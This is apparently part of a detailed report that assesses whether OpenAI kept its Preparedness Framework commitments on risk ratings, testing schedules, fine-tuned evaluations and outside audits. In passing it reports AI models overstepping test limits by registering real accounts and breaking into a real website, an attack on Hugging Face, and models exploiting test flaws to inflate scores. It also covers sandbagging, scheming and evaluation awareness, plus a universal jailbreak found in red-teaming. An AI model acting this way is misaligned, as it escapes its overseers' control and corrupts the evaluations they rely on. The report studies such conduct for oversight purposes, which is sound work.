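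The ratings became coarser. The 2025 framework dropped the low and medium levels, so OpenAI reports only whether a model has reached high or critical capability. Under the beta framework, readers could see o3-mini move from low to medium in autonomy, a sign that the risk was growing before it reached the point where OpenAI would have to act. The new ratings would not show that change. The day after the rewrite, OpenAI published the first card under the 2025 framework, for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, and reported that neither reached the high threshold in any tracked category. To judge how close the models had come, readers had to interpret the individual test results.

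OpenAI also stopped giving a second score after mitigations. A model that can help with a biological weapon now keeps its high rating however good its safeguards are, and OpenAI argues separately that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This improves on the beta framework in one respect, because a model's score could have dropped from high to medium under the beta once the model learned to refuse dangerous requests, even though it still had the underlying ability. But readers now get a written argument instead of a rating they could compare across models.

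By August 2025 the ratings had begun to reflect caution as well as measurement. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* says the company decided to "treat" gpt-5-thinking as having high biological and chemical capability, as it had done with its ChatGPT agent. OpenAI did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. Such a rating shows more about which safeguards OpenAI thought it should apply than about what the model can do.

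The ratings rose quickly in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), from March, describes the first general-purpose model for which OpenAI implemented its mitigations for high cybersecurity capability. In July, OpenAI rated all three models in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) high in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, gives the first critical rating, for cybersecurity. The latest major pair, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, followed in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that their ratings differ only on AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research.

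OpenAI usually states the ratings in a sentence or two near the start of a card. Readers can assemble those sentences into something like the old scorecard:

| Models | Date of ratings | Cybersecurity | Biological and chemical | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | 9 July 2026 | High | High | Below high |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, new versions | August 2026 | High | High | Below high |
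| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | Critical | High | High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November 2026 | Critical | High | Below high |

The August row records an improvement over the beta period. OpenAI had changed two models without renaming them, and *GPT-5.6 August Updates* restated their unchanged ratings. It also distinguished the new versions from the July ones, which some OpenAI products were still using. OpenAI had done nothing comparable when it revised GPT-4o.

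OpenAI now also corrects its cards after publication. The card for GPT-6 Astra has a dated change log with six entries from September 2026. In one, OpenAI corrected results on a health test that it had set up wrongly, and in another it added an appendix on two related models. No entry changes Astra's rating in any tracked category, but readers would have an obvious place to look if OpenAI revised a rating.

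The evidence behind the ratings is also better organised than in the first cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for the tests used to assess high biological capability, those used to assess critical capability, and those included only for information, so readers can see which tests apply to which threshold.

OpenAI still has no single table of current ratings. The nearest equivalent is *Deployment safety*, a web page that lists system cards, addenda and updates, including several from October 2026 or later. The page makes these documents easy to find, but readers who want to know the highest risk level among the models OpenAI currently offers have to open the cards one by one and work out which versions are still in use.

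### The safety evaluations hub

In May 2025, a month after the rewrite, OpenAI launched another web page, the *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), which more closely resembles a dynamic scorecard. Visitors could choose a test and compare OpenAI's models on it. OpenAI explained there that system cards give safety results at launch, whereas the hub would let it share them "on an ongoing basis", and that it planned to update the page "periodically". Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* also presented regular updates as a main feature of the page.

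The hub covers different risks, however. At launch it had four kinds of test:

- whether a model refuses to produce content that OpenAI forbids;
- whether it resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training;
- how often it makes factual errors;
- whether it puts instructions from OpenAI and from software developers ahead of conflicting ones from users.

None of these measures whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a hardened computer system. Jailbreak results give some indication of how well the safeguards would hold, but not of what a model could do without them. OpenAI described the results as a subset of its safety tests and told readers to consider them alongside its system cards and Preparedness assessments. So the hub is a standing page that compares models over time, as OpenAI promised the scorecard would be, but it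 doesn't cover the risks the scorecard was meant to track.

There is limited evidence that OpenAI has kept the hub up to date. One copy of the page still gives the launch date, 14 May 2025, as its last update. In October 2025, OpenAI listed the hub among its transparency measures in *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025). This shows that the company still regarded the page as active, but not that it had added results. A third-party tutorial, *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, includes SimpleQA Verified, a newer factual test that was not on the page at launch. This suggests at least one later update, but not regular upkeep through 2026.

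## Whether models were tested on the promised schedule and in their most dangerous form

The ratings in OpenAI's scorecards depend on when the company tested each model and which version it tested. In the beta framework, OpenAI promised to test models "continually", including before, during and after training. It also promised to test them without mitigations, in the form most useful to an attacker.

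### The schedule and the compute trigger

A model's abilities can grow throughout training. Developers save copies along the way, called checkpoints, which they can test before training finishes. In the beta framework, OpenAI promised to test models periodically during training and gave one numerical trigger for testing, a more than twofold increase in effective compute. The launch announcement, as quoted in *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, applied this promise to "all our frontier models".

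Because effective compute includes gains from algorithms, a more efficient training method makes the next test due sooner. Suppose OpenAI trained its last model with 100 units of computing power and now trains a successor with a method that gets 1.6 times as much from each unit. The first test is due just after 125 units, when the new run passes 200 units of effective compute (125 × 1.6). Counting only hardware would put that test at 200 units. If the run continues to 625 units, or 1,000 effective units, further tests are due just past 400 and 800 effective units, and another after training.

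OpenAI didn't say what the doubling should be measured from, though the natural starting point is the last model or checkpoint it tested. It also didn't explain how it would measure gains from algorithms, so two honest engineers could disagree about when in a run the doubling occurred.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, recommends earlier testing and better forecasting in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). Its reason is that developing powerful models and using them inside a company can endanger the public even before release. On this point, the beta framework was better than a policy that requires tests only before release.

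The compute trigger was easier to apply to some models than others. OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as its "largest and most knowledgeable model yet" and said it had scaled up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, beyond GPT-4o. Compute therefore probably doubled at least once, but OpenAI has not published the figures needed to count the doublings. The trigger is harder to apply to reasoning models such as o1. As OpenAI later acknowledged, advances in reasoning can produce new abilities with less training than before, so a dangerous jump in ability might come without any doubling. The beta framework allowed for this by also requiring tests after a "major algorithmic breakthrough", but it did not define the term.

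### Why a fine-tuned version can do more

Tests of a released chatbot may not show what its underlying model can do, most obviously because OpenAI trains the chatbot to refuse dangerous requests. A tester who asks how to grow a pathogen and gets a refusal learns something about the safeguards but very little about the model's knowledge of biology.

Even with its refusals removed, a model that has absorbed the relevant facts from thousands of papers may give vague, textbook-like answers when asked why a laboratory procedure keeps failing. Extra training, or fine-tuning, on worked examples of such problems may teach it to apply what it knows. Prompting can sometimes achieve this too, but fine-tuning often gets further. Fine-tuning also makes it harder for a model to sandbag, meaning to perform worse in a test than in real use.

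In the beta framework, OpenAI wrote that fine-tuning "may better elicit model capabilities" in a particular category. It promised to test fine-tuned versions of its models as well as base models given carefully tailored prompts.

### What OpenAI reported testing

OpenAI reported in the GPT-4o system card that it ran evaluations "throughout model training and development", with a final sweep before launch, and used several methods to draw out the model's abilities, "including custom training where relevant". It had already said on the launch page in May 2024 that it tested versions with and without safety mitigations. OpenAI did not report how many checkpoints it tested or how much effective compute separated them.

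The biology tests provide the clearest example of a specially trained version. OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions about creating a biological threat with help from the internet, GPT-4o, or a research-only version of GPT-4o that it had trained to answer risky biology questions without refusing. Testing this version met the promise to test without mitigations, but only partly met the promise to test a model fine-tuned for misuse, because OpenAI reported training it to answer such questions, not to make it better at biology.

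To test GPT-4o's cybersecurity capabilities, OpenAI gave it hacking tools, up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt and ten attempts at each of 172 tasks from hacking competitions. The model completed 19% of the high-school tasks, none of the college-level ones and 1% of the professional ones. It often failed to change course when its first strategy didn't work. Training on hacking tasks might reduce that weakness, but OpenAI didn't describe any version of GPT-4o trained for hacking. In the autonomy tests, the model failed all 100 trials of tasks related to copying itself and acquiring resources, although it completed some of the steps.

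GPT-4o scored so low that fine-tuning probably would not have raised it to the high level in either category. The promise mattered more for later models, which were closer to the thresholds, but the public evidence of fine-tuning is weaker for those models.

OpenAI rated a version of o3-mini labelled "Pre-Mitigation" as medium, so it did score that model without its safeguards. But *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, The Decoder's summary of a *Financial Times* investigation, reports that the o3-mini card's only result from a fine-tuned model on a biology task was for GPT-4o. Fine-tuning had enabled that older model to solve the task, but OpenAI gave no equivalent result for o1 or o3-mini, so readers could not tell how much difference fine-tuning would make to the newer models.

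OpenAI tested versions of deep research from before and after mitigations against prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads, and published the comparison. Prompt injection is a product safety risk rather than a tracked category, but the test shows that OpenAI had both versions available. There is no public sign that OpenAI tested versions of GPT-4.5 fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse.

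The promise to test fine-tuned versions is best rated "kept late or in part". OpenAI did some of this testing on GPT-4o, but the available evidence suggests it didn't do the same for its stronger models. There is also partial evidence that OpenAI kept its promise to test after mitigations, mainly its general statement about GPT-4o.

The testing schedule is harder to judge. OpenAI credibly says it tested GPT-4o throughout training, but no public evidence shows that it tested at every doubling of effective compute.

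### Reports of shortened testing

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first major chance to apply the framework, and staff felt pressure to hurry. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, that testers had compressed the evaluations into a single week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. One of the paper's three anonymous sources said, "We basically failed at the process."

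OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the Preparedness team confirmed that the evaluations had taken one week. He said this was enough time to complete them, but that the schedule had been "squeezed" and the team was rethinking its approach. OpenAI's scorecard for GPT-4o is dated 8 May, which fits this account.

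The same team member gave details that count in OpenAI's favour. In April he had agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. If the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would release an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. His team held practice runs in the weeks before the launch and had human evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The earlier testing also supports OpenAI's statement that it tested GPT-4o during development.

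None of this broke a promise, because OpenAI never set a minimum length for its tests. The more serious concern is the time left to analyse the results, which the team had warned the SAG would be limited. The framework relied on the SAG's judgment of those results.

Held told the *Post* that OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future. But nine months later, the *Financial Times* reported that testers were getting only days for the newest models, including o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarised the story on 11 April, four days before OpenAI replaced the beta framework. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less."

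The comparison with GPT-4 is less damning than it sounds, because OpenAI tested that model before the framework existed and has since automated many of its tests. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. But automation mostly speeds up tests that OpenAI already knows how to run. It saves less time when experts have to probe a model for dangers nobody anticipated, or when staff have to build a dataset and fine-tune a special version of the model.

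City AM also reports that some researchers thought OpenAI was no longer rigorously testing for risks such as biological weapons. Testing does not appear to have stopped, since OpenAI rated every main model for CBRN risk in its published system cards. The cards are more consistent with The Decoder's narrower report that OpenAI had tested specially fine-tuned versions of only its older models.

The *Financial Times* also reported that OpenAI had tested checkpoints, versions of its models that it developed further before release. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. If so, a result well below a threshold would probably still hold. A result close to the threshold would be less reassuring, as would any result followed by substantial further training, since the last stages can add abilities as well as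 safeguards. The beta framework called for tests after training as well as during it, so testing a late checkpoint satisfies the promise only if the remaining changes were trivial.

OpenAI defended its approach to fine-tuning by saying that there is no standard requirement to do it, and that the company follows best practice and is open about its methods. The industry had no such requirement, but OpenAI had set one for itself in December 2023, and it was still in force when the story appeared. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that when a reporter asked about the story a few days later, a spokesperson pointed to the newly updated framework and said that OpenAI's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous". The update cannot show whether OpenAI had followed the 2023 version.

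### Adler's criticism and the new rule

The most detailed criticism of OpenAI's record on fine-tuning came from Steven Adler, a former employee who wrote in Lawfare that he had led its work on dangerous capabilities and designed some of the industry's first tests for bioweapons abilities. His 2025 essay *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* argues that companies underestimate the risks of their models when they don't test versions specially trained for a dangerous task. Adler wrote that only OpenAI had committed to such tests, and called its vision "truly laudable and great". But after reviewing the company's public reports, he found it unclear whether OpenAI was keeping that commitment.

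One reader objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet at release, because people keep building better scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). Someone replied that this was generally true, but that companies sometimes have specialised versions in-house and don't seem to test those either. The objection is a good reason to repeat tests after release, but it doesn't explain why a company would leave out a version it could build beforehand.

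Adler's evidence comes from public reports, which can't rule out private tests. But OpenAI had good reason to mention such tests when the *Financial Times* questioned it. In its reported reply, OpenAI said that no standard required them, that it followed best practice and that it was open about its methods, but it did not mention testing fine-tuned versions of its newer models.

When OpenAI replaced the framework, Adler accused it of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by dropping the requirement to test fine-tuned models. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, also quote him as "overall happy" to see the document updated. The word "quietly" is fair, because OpenAI's change log described the new testing passage as providing "more detail" and did not mention removing the old promise.

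The 2025 framework addresses the underlying problem. OpenAI now aims to measure what an attacker could realistically get out of the model it plans to release. It tests a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, at the most capable settings and with the best available scaffolds. It also fine-tunes the model if an attacker could do so, for example because OpenAI will release the weights. In 2025, the company applied this approach to its open-weight model gpt-oss by testing whether malicious fine-tuning could bring the model to the high level. METR (2025) reviewed the method.

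How much this covers depends on who has the model:

| Who has the model | What they could do | What the 2025 framework requires |
|---|---|---|
| A ChatGPT user with a jailbreak | Get around the refusals | Tests of a version that seldom refuses |
| Anyone, once OpenAI releases the weights | Fine-tune the model for any purpose | Tests of fine-tuned versions |
| A customer whom OpenAI allows to fine-tune | Train the model for a task, within OpenAI's limits | A fresh assessment if the change makes the earlier reports inapplicable |
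| A thief who steals the weights | Fine-tune the model for any purpose | No specific test of fine-tuned versions |

The new rule is a reasonable way to save testing effort when people can use a model only through OpenAI's own service. Most users can't retrain the model, so testing what they could do if they had the weights would overstate the risk they pose.

The main gap is the case where a model is stolen. OpenAI requires stronger security once a model reaches the high level, but it decides whether a model has reached that level partly from tests without task-specific fine-tuning. If those tests underestimate the model, OpenAI may protect it too weakly against thieves who could bring out its hidden abilities. OpenAI partly allows for this by treating any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. This is sensible, but it doesn't show how far above that bound the model's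 true level is.

The new rule also gives OpenAI less early warning. Testing a fine-tuned version of today's model can show roughly what the next general model will do without special training, which would give it more time to prepare safeguards.

OpenAI also relaxed the schedule. It dropped the compute trigger and now brings a checkpoint under the framework only if its forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for models covered by the EU AI Act, does include legal compute thresholds, but a fixed threshold does not replace a test at every doubling. Whether OpenAI tests during training now depends much more on the quality of its forecasts.

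### Forecasts and "unknown unknowns"

Under the beta framework, if OpenAI forecast that a model would reach the high level in any category, it had to strengthen security by the time the model got there. To allow enough time, OpenAI promised an internal "preparedness roadmap" and research on how dangerous abilities grow with scale.

In February 2025 OpenAI still described the Preparedness team as focused on "identifying, forecasting and quantifying" frontier capabilities. Two months later, a spokesperson told Obsolete that preparedness work was spread across several teams. OpenAI published at least one forecast for a specific category while the beta framework was in force. In its February 2025 deep research system card, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross the high threshold "in the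 near future". It gave no date, and there is no public evidence that it made the regular forecasts it had promised across all four categories.

The search for "unknown unknowns" left slightly more evidence. OpenAI added no new tracked category to the beta framework, but the 2025 version introduced five "research categories", areas that OpenAI wanted to study before deciding whether to track them. Three came from the beta's categories (long-range autonomy, self-replication, and nuclear and radiological threats), while sandbagging and undermining safeguards had no category of their own in the beta.

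These additions may have come as much from outsiders as from an internal search. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had already examined GPT-4o for scheming, and the definition of scheming in the August 2024 system card included gaming evaluations and undermining security measures. The new categories show that OpenAI paid attention to emerging risks, but they don't establish that it ran the continual process it had promised, so the verdict on that process is "no public evidence".

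## Whether outsiders audited the evaluations

OpenAI ran most of the tests behind its scorecards, so readers have to trust that it ran them properly and reported the results accurately. In the beta framework, OpenAI promised that independent third parties would check both by auditing the scorecard evaluations "to ensure accurate reporting of results".

Auditors could either reproduce OpenAI's findings or review its methodology. Reproducing a finding means rerunning OpenAI's test on the same version of the model and comparing the scores, which requires access to the model and the test questions, and sometimes a lot of computing power. Reviewing the methodology means examining how OpenAI built, ran and scored the test, which requires documents, transcripts and some time with the staff. The promise also covered the "corresponding mitigations", so auditors were to check OpenAI's claims about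 its safeguards.

### When an audit was due

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) was to decide how often audits took place, and leadership or the board could request one at any time. Both of the framework's example scenarios include an audit. In one, a model is rated "high" for persuasion, and the audit comes just before release. In the other, OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach "critical" for cybersecurity, and an audit confirms that the mitigated model rates "high" or lower before development continues.

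The audit clause covers scorecard evaluations in general, whatever their results. A defender could argue from these scenarios that no audit was due, because no published rating reached high while the beta framework was in force. But that reading would defeat the purpose of an audit, because if OpenAI's tests understated a model's abilities, the model would score medium and no outsider would examine the faulty tests.

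OpenAI promised only to show any audit trails to the board and, with redactions, to its staff, so an audit could have happened without the public knowing.

### Four kinds of outside check

People often use "audit" loosely for any outside involvement in safety, but four different activities go by that name.

An audit of results checks the developer's own findings. The clearest example at OpenAI is an August 2025 review of its tests on gpt-oss, an open-weight model.

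METR's estimates of a model's "time horizon" are an example of external testing. The time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) red-teamed GPT-5.5, attacking its safeguards to see whether they held. UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method that got harmful hacking content out of the model for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied.

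OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification, two widely used checks on how a company protects its information. These audits can show whether OpenAI restricts access to its model weights, but not whether it measured a model's knowledge of biology correctly.

In 2023, OpenAI distinguished audits from external testing. Directly below the audit clause, it separately promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" for its releases, so that outsiders could test models in more depth. This second clause would have been unnecessary if external testing counted as an audit.

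A test score can depend heavily on decisions that readers never see. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. Its staff then read the model's attempts, found that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, according to eWeek (2026). METR found these problems in its own tests, and an auditor would look for the same problems in OpenAI's.

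### What the outside testers did

OpenAI gave outsiders considerable access during the beta period. In a submission on the OECD's website, *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI reported that Apollo Research had tested o1 for scheming and METR had tested it on autonomy and AI research tasks. In December 2024 the company invited safety researchers to apply for early access to its next models. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* describes this as an addition to its existing work with outside testing organisations and the US and UK government institutes. OpenAI kept its promise of external access, which set no minimum level.

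OpenAI told the OECD that this outside work added "an additional layer of validation for key risks", but the examples it gave were of outsiders running their own tests rather than auditing OpenAI's. Readers could learn from Apollo's tests that o1 sometimes schemes, for example, but not whether OpenAI scored its own biology tests correctly.

The table covers the main outside bodies OpenAI has worked with on its models since GPT-4o. SecureBio specialises in biological risks and Irregular in cybersecurity. CAISI is the US government's institute for testing AI. Reasoning traces are records of a model's intermediate thinking.

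| Outside body | Models, access and time | What it did | Did it check OpenAI's own results? | What it could publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | o1; early and final versions of o3; reasoning traces since GPT-5 | Tested autonomy and AI research ability | For gpt-oss; on other models it ran its own tests | Its own reports; OpenAI had to approve those on GPT-5, gpt-oss and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
| Apollo Research | GPT-4o and o1; early and final versions of o3; reasoning traces since GPT-5 | Tested for scheming and deliberate underperformance | No, it ran its own tests | Its own report on o1, after OpenAI's review |
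| UK AISI | Early and final versions of o3; unreleased safeguards, May to August 2025; GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 | Attacked safeguards; tested hacking in simulated networks | No, it ran its own tests | Its own GPT-5.5 evaluation and an account of a 2026 testing incident |
| US CAISI | Early and final versions of o3 | Tested o3; later did joint red-teaming | No sign that it did | OpenAI published an account of the joint work |
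| SecureBio | gpt-oss-120b, including a version fine-tuned for misuse | Tested biological abilities; reviewed OpenAI's method | Yes, for gpt-oss | OpenAI summarised its findings |
| Irregular | GPT-5; more recent models in July 2026 | Set hacking challenges | No, it ran its own tests | Its own report on GPT-5, after OpenAI's review |
| Daniel Kang | Documents and a one-hour meeting on gpt-oss | Reviewed OpenAI's method | Yes, for gpt-oss | OpenAI summarised the reviewers' advice |

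OpenAI gave the details for o3 in its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), where it also named Pattern Labs as a tester.

UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, and the two teams met roughly weekly, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The institute had model variants without some of the usual guardrails and could see into OpenAI's internal monitoring. It submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports, according to LLMBase's summary. This was strong red-teaming and led OpenAI to fix its safeguards, but it took place after the beta framework had lapsed.

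Apollo's work on GPT-5.5 shows that test scores without reasoning traces can be more reassuring than the evidence justifies. Apollo told the model that high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release or remove some of its abilities, then checked whether it underperformed on purpose. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, but in 52% of these trials its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected it was being tested, compared with 0% in trials without the threat.

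There is no public evidence that anyone audited OpenAI's scorecard results between December 2023 and April 2025. OpenAI could have commissioned an audit privately, but a later publication makes this unlikely. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) describes how the company works with outside assessors. It gives the gpt-oss review as its example of a methodology review, and OpenAI wrote that it hoped to extend the approach. An earlier audit of the scorecards would have been an obvious example to include.

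### Who pays and who approves

Outside testers work under conditions that limit their independence. According to contract excerpts that OpenAI published, testers must get the company's written approval before publishing, and results from unreleased models count as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential material and check facts.

The known effects of this rule are modest. After METR published its GPT-5 report, Lucas Sato of METR listed what it had taken out: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. He wrote that these removals hadn't affected METR's conclusions or tone, and he thought the review reasonable because the report was "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". METR therefore didn't regard its best-known work for OpenAI as the formal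 kind of check that an audit should be.

OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in cash or in credits for using its models, and says that payment never depends on the result, but some decline it. METR takes no payment for such assessments but accepts credits, and it used about $400,000 worth in one 2026 investigation. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but those auditors are bound by professional standards and legal duties that AI testers mostly lack.

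### The gpt-oss review

As far as is known, OpenAI came closest to keeping the promise in August 2025, nearly four months after it replaced the beta framework. It was about to release gpt-oss-120b and wanted to know whether an attacker who downloaded the model could fine-tune it to the high level in biology or cybersecurity.

To find out, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model as an attacker might, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They trained one version on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking challenges. They also rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests so that it would stop refusing them. Even after this training, the model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its High threshold in both areas.

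OpenAI then asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data, and results from the same technique on an older model, o4-mini. They also had a one-hour question session with the researchers.

OpenAI would consider a recommendation only if it concerned catastrophic risk, improved the way OpenAI drew out or tested dangerous abilities, and was feasible within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR noted that an earlier version of the guidelines had also included mitigations, which the beta framework's audit promise covered. OpenAI didn't ask METR about whether to release the weights, or about better-resourced actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then shares the result.

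In its model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI reports that the reviewers made 22 recommendations. It acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers marked as urgent. METR made 17 of the recommendations and marked six of them urgent. These totals are slightly inconsistent, because they leave the other two reviewers with five recommendations in total but six urgent ones. OpenAI may have split or relabelled some items when counting.

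The two organisations also disagree slightly about how many of METR's recommendations OpenAI adopted:

| METR's recommendations | Made | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Mitigations | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

According to METR, OpenAI counted nine as adopted. The most likely explanation for the difference is a request for clear criteria for the high rating, which OpenAI lists as implemented but METR considers only partly addressed.

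Several of the changes were substantial. Much of the discussion concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which a model has to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so METR thought that test might determine whether OpenAI rated a model high. METR asked for further checks. An earlier version of the test had overstated the models' performance, which made them look more dangerous than they were, and OpenAI fixed the problems and reran all the models.

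OpenAI also added training data on faulty laboratory procedures and built a new test, TroubleshootingBench, from 52 procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories. The questions weren't available online, so a model couldn't have memorised the answers. OpenAI tried stronger software for running the model in its hacking tests, and separated failures caused by refusals from those caused by lack of ability.

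OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations. The first was to let the model make several attempts in every test and keep the best answer. OpenAI had already done this in some tests and expected to gain little from extending it to the rest. The second was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for a high rating, because it captured real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that removing it would leave a major gap. The third was to compare how often open and closed models refused. OpenAI thought this would reveal little because its closed models hardly ever refused the harmless stand-in tasks.

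The main unresolved issue was the threshold for rating a model high. METR asked what results would lead OpenAI to give that rating. OpenAI first described a "holistic process" and later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but didn't share them or explain how it had chosen them. The choice of threshold can decide whether a model "passes". On one of the biology tests in the model card, every model beat 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. Without knowing the thresholds, reviewers who could check the measurements couldn't check whether OpenAI had drawn the right conclusion from them.

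SecureBio ran its own biology tests on the fine-tuned model. The model generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, then the strongest open-weight model SecureBio had for comparison, but was less reliable and thorough than o3. This agrees with OpenAI's finding, but SecureBio used different tests, so it didn't reproduce OpenAI's scores.

METR had to show OpenAI its account of the review before publishing. It made one material edit at OpenAI's request, removing a reference to differences between the draft paper and the published one. METR still criticises OpenAI in the final account for withholding its thresholds, so the company did allow it to publish an unwelcome conclusion. But readers can't learn from METR what changed between the draft and the final paper.

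This review would have counted as an audit under the beta framework if OpenAI had commissioned it in 2024. The reviewers examined OpenAI's method, their recommendations went to the SAG, and OpenAI published which ones it had accepted. The review covered only one release and two of the three tracked categories in the 2025 framework, but the beta framework didn't require a single audit to cover more than that.

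### What replaced the promise

OpenAI had already dropped the audit clause by then. Under the 2025 framework, outsiders test a model's dangerous abilities if OpenAI decides that "a deployment warrants deeper testing", and only "when available and feasible". Similar conditions apply to having outsiders try to break the safeguards. The SAG "may opt" to ask independent experts about the evidence it is reviewing, which is the closest remaining provision to an audit of results.

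OpenAI lists 12 key changes at the end of the updated framework. The list includes the demotion of safety drills but not the removal of the audit promise. The verdict for the period since April 2025 is "withdrawn".

Under the new wording, one reason OpenAI gives for bringing in outsiders is a worrying result in its own Capabilities Report. If its tests understate a model's abilities, the report will contain no worrying result, and OpenAI may see no need for an outside check. Routine audits avoid this problem because they happen regardless of the company's own results.

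OpenAI still requires outside auditors to check its security controls regularly for models at the high level, and it promises to publish summaries of the findings. It therefore still accepts that outsiders should verify some of its safety work, and information security has long had auditors who can do this.

In its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers its legal obligations, OpenAI relies mainly on its own reviews. It describes "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" and an assessment of the framework at least every 12 months, and says it "may solicit" advice from outside experts.

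The best-known outside investigation of OpenAI in 2026 followed its models' attack on Hugging Face in July. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines how the models behaved, using more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI set the dates in scope and could redact non-public information. The company's own investigation and its plans to fix the problems were out of scope, so METR didn't assess whether OpenAI had followed its framework.

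OpenAI was nonetheless more open than it had to be. It had planned a two-day visit, and twice invited the team back after they raised questions about the data. METR acknowledged that it needs good working relationships with AI companies, and that the risk of discouraging them from inviting investigators in future had influenced some of its editorial judgments, but it stood by its conclusions.

### Whether suitable auditors existed

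OpenAI's best excuse for the missing audits is that there was nobody to carry them out. No profession of AI auditors existed in 2023, and the framework's example scenarios allowed that OpenAI might not find any. Madry had said the company was helping to build the field. In November 2025, OpenAI also argued that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise for worst-case tests like those on gpt-oss.

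Events in 2026 give this argument some support. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had exceeded the intended limits of tests run by two experienced partners. UK AISI had given GPT-5.6 Sol internet access without clearly telling it what uses were allowed, and the model registered accounts with real outside services. At Irregular, a faulty setup connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet, and the model broke into a real website that had the same name as the fictional target. OpenAI promised to review its approach to outside testing. If specialists can lose control of such tests, a company has reason to be careful about who runs them.

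But these difficulties mostly affect auditors who run the models themselves. The beta framework also allowed auditors to review the methodology instead, and OpenAI chose this for gpt-oss, citing the cost of worst-case testing. Two organisations and one individual carried out that review using documents, transcripts and a meeting. The shortage of auditors may explain why OpenAI didn't have every scorecard audited, but it is a weak explanation for why it had none audited. METR was already testing OpenAI's models in 2024, when the first real scorecards appeared, and OpenAI could have asked it or a similar auditor to review how the company had tested GPT-4o or o1. There is no public sign that OpenAI looked for auditors and failed to find any.

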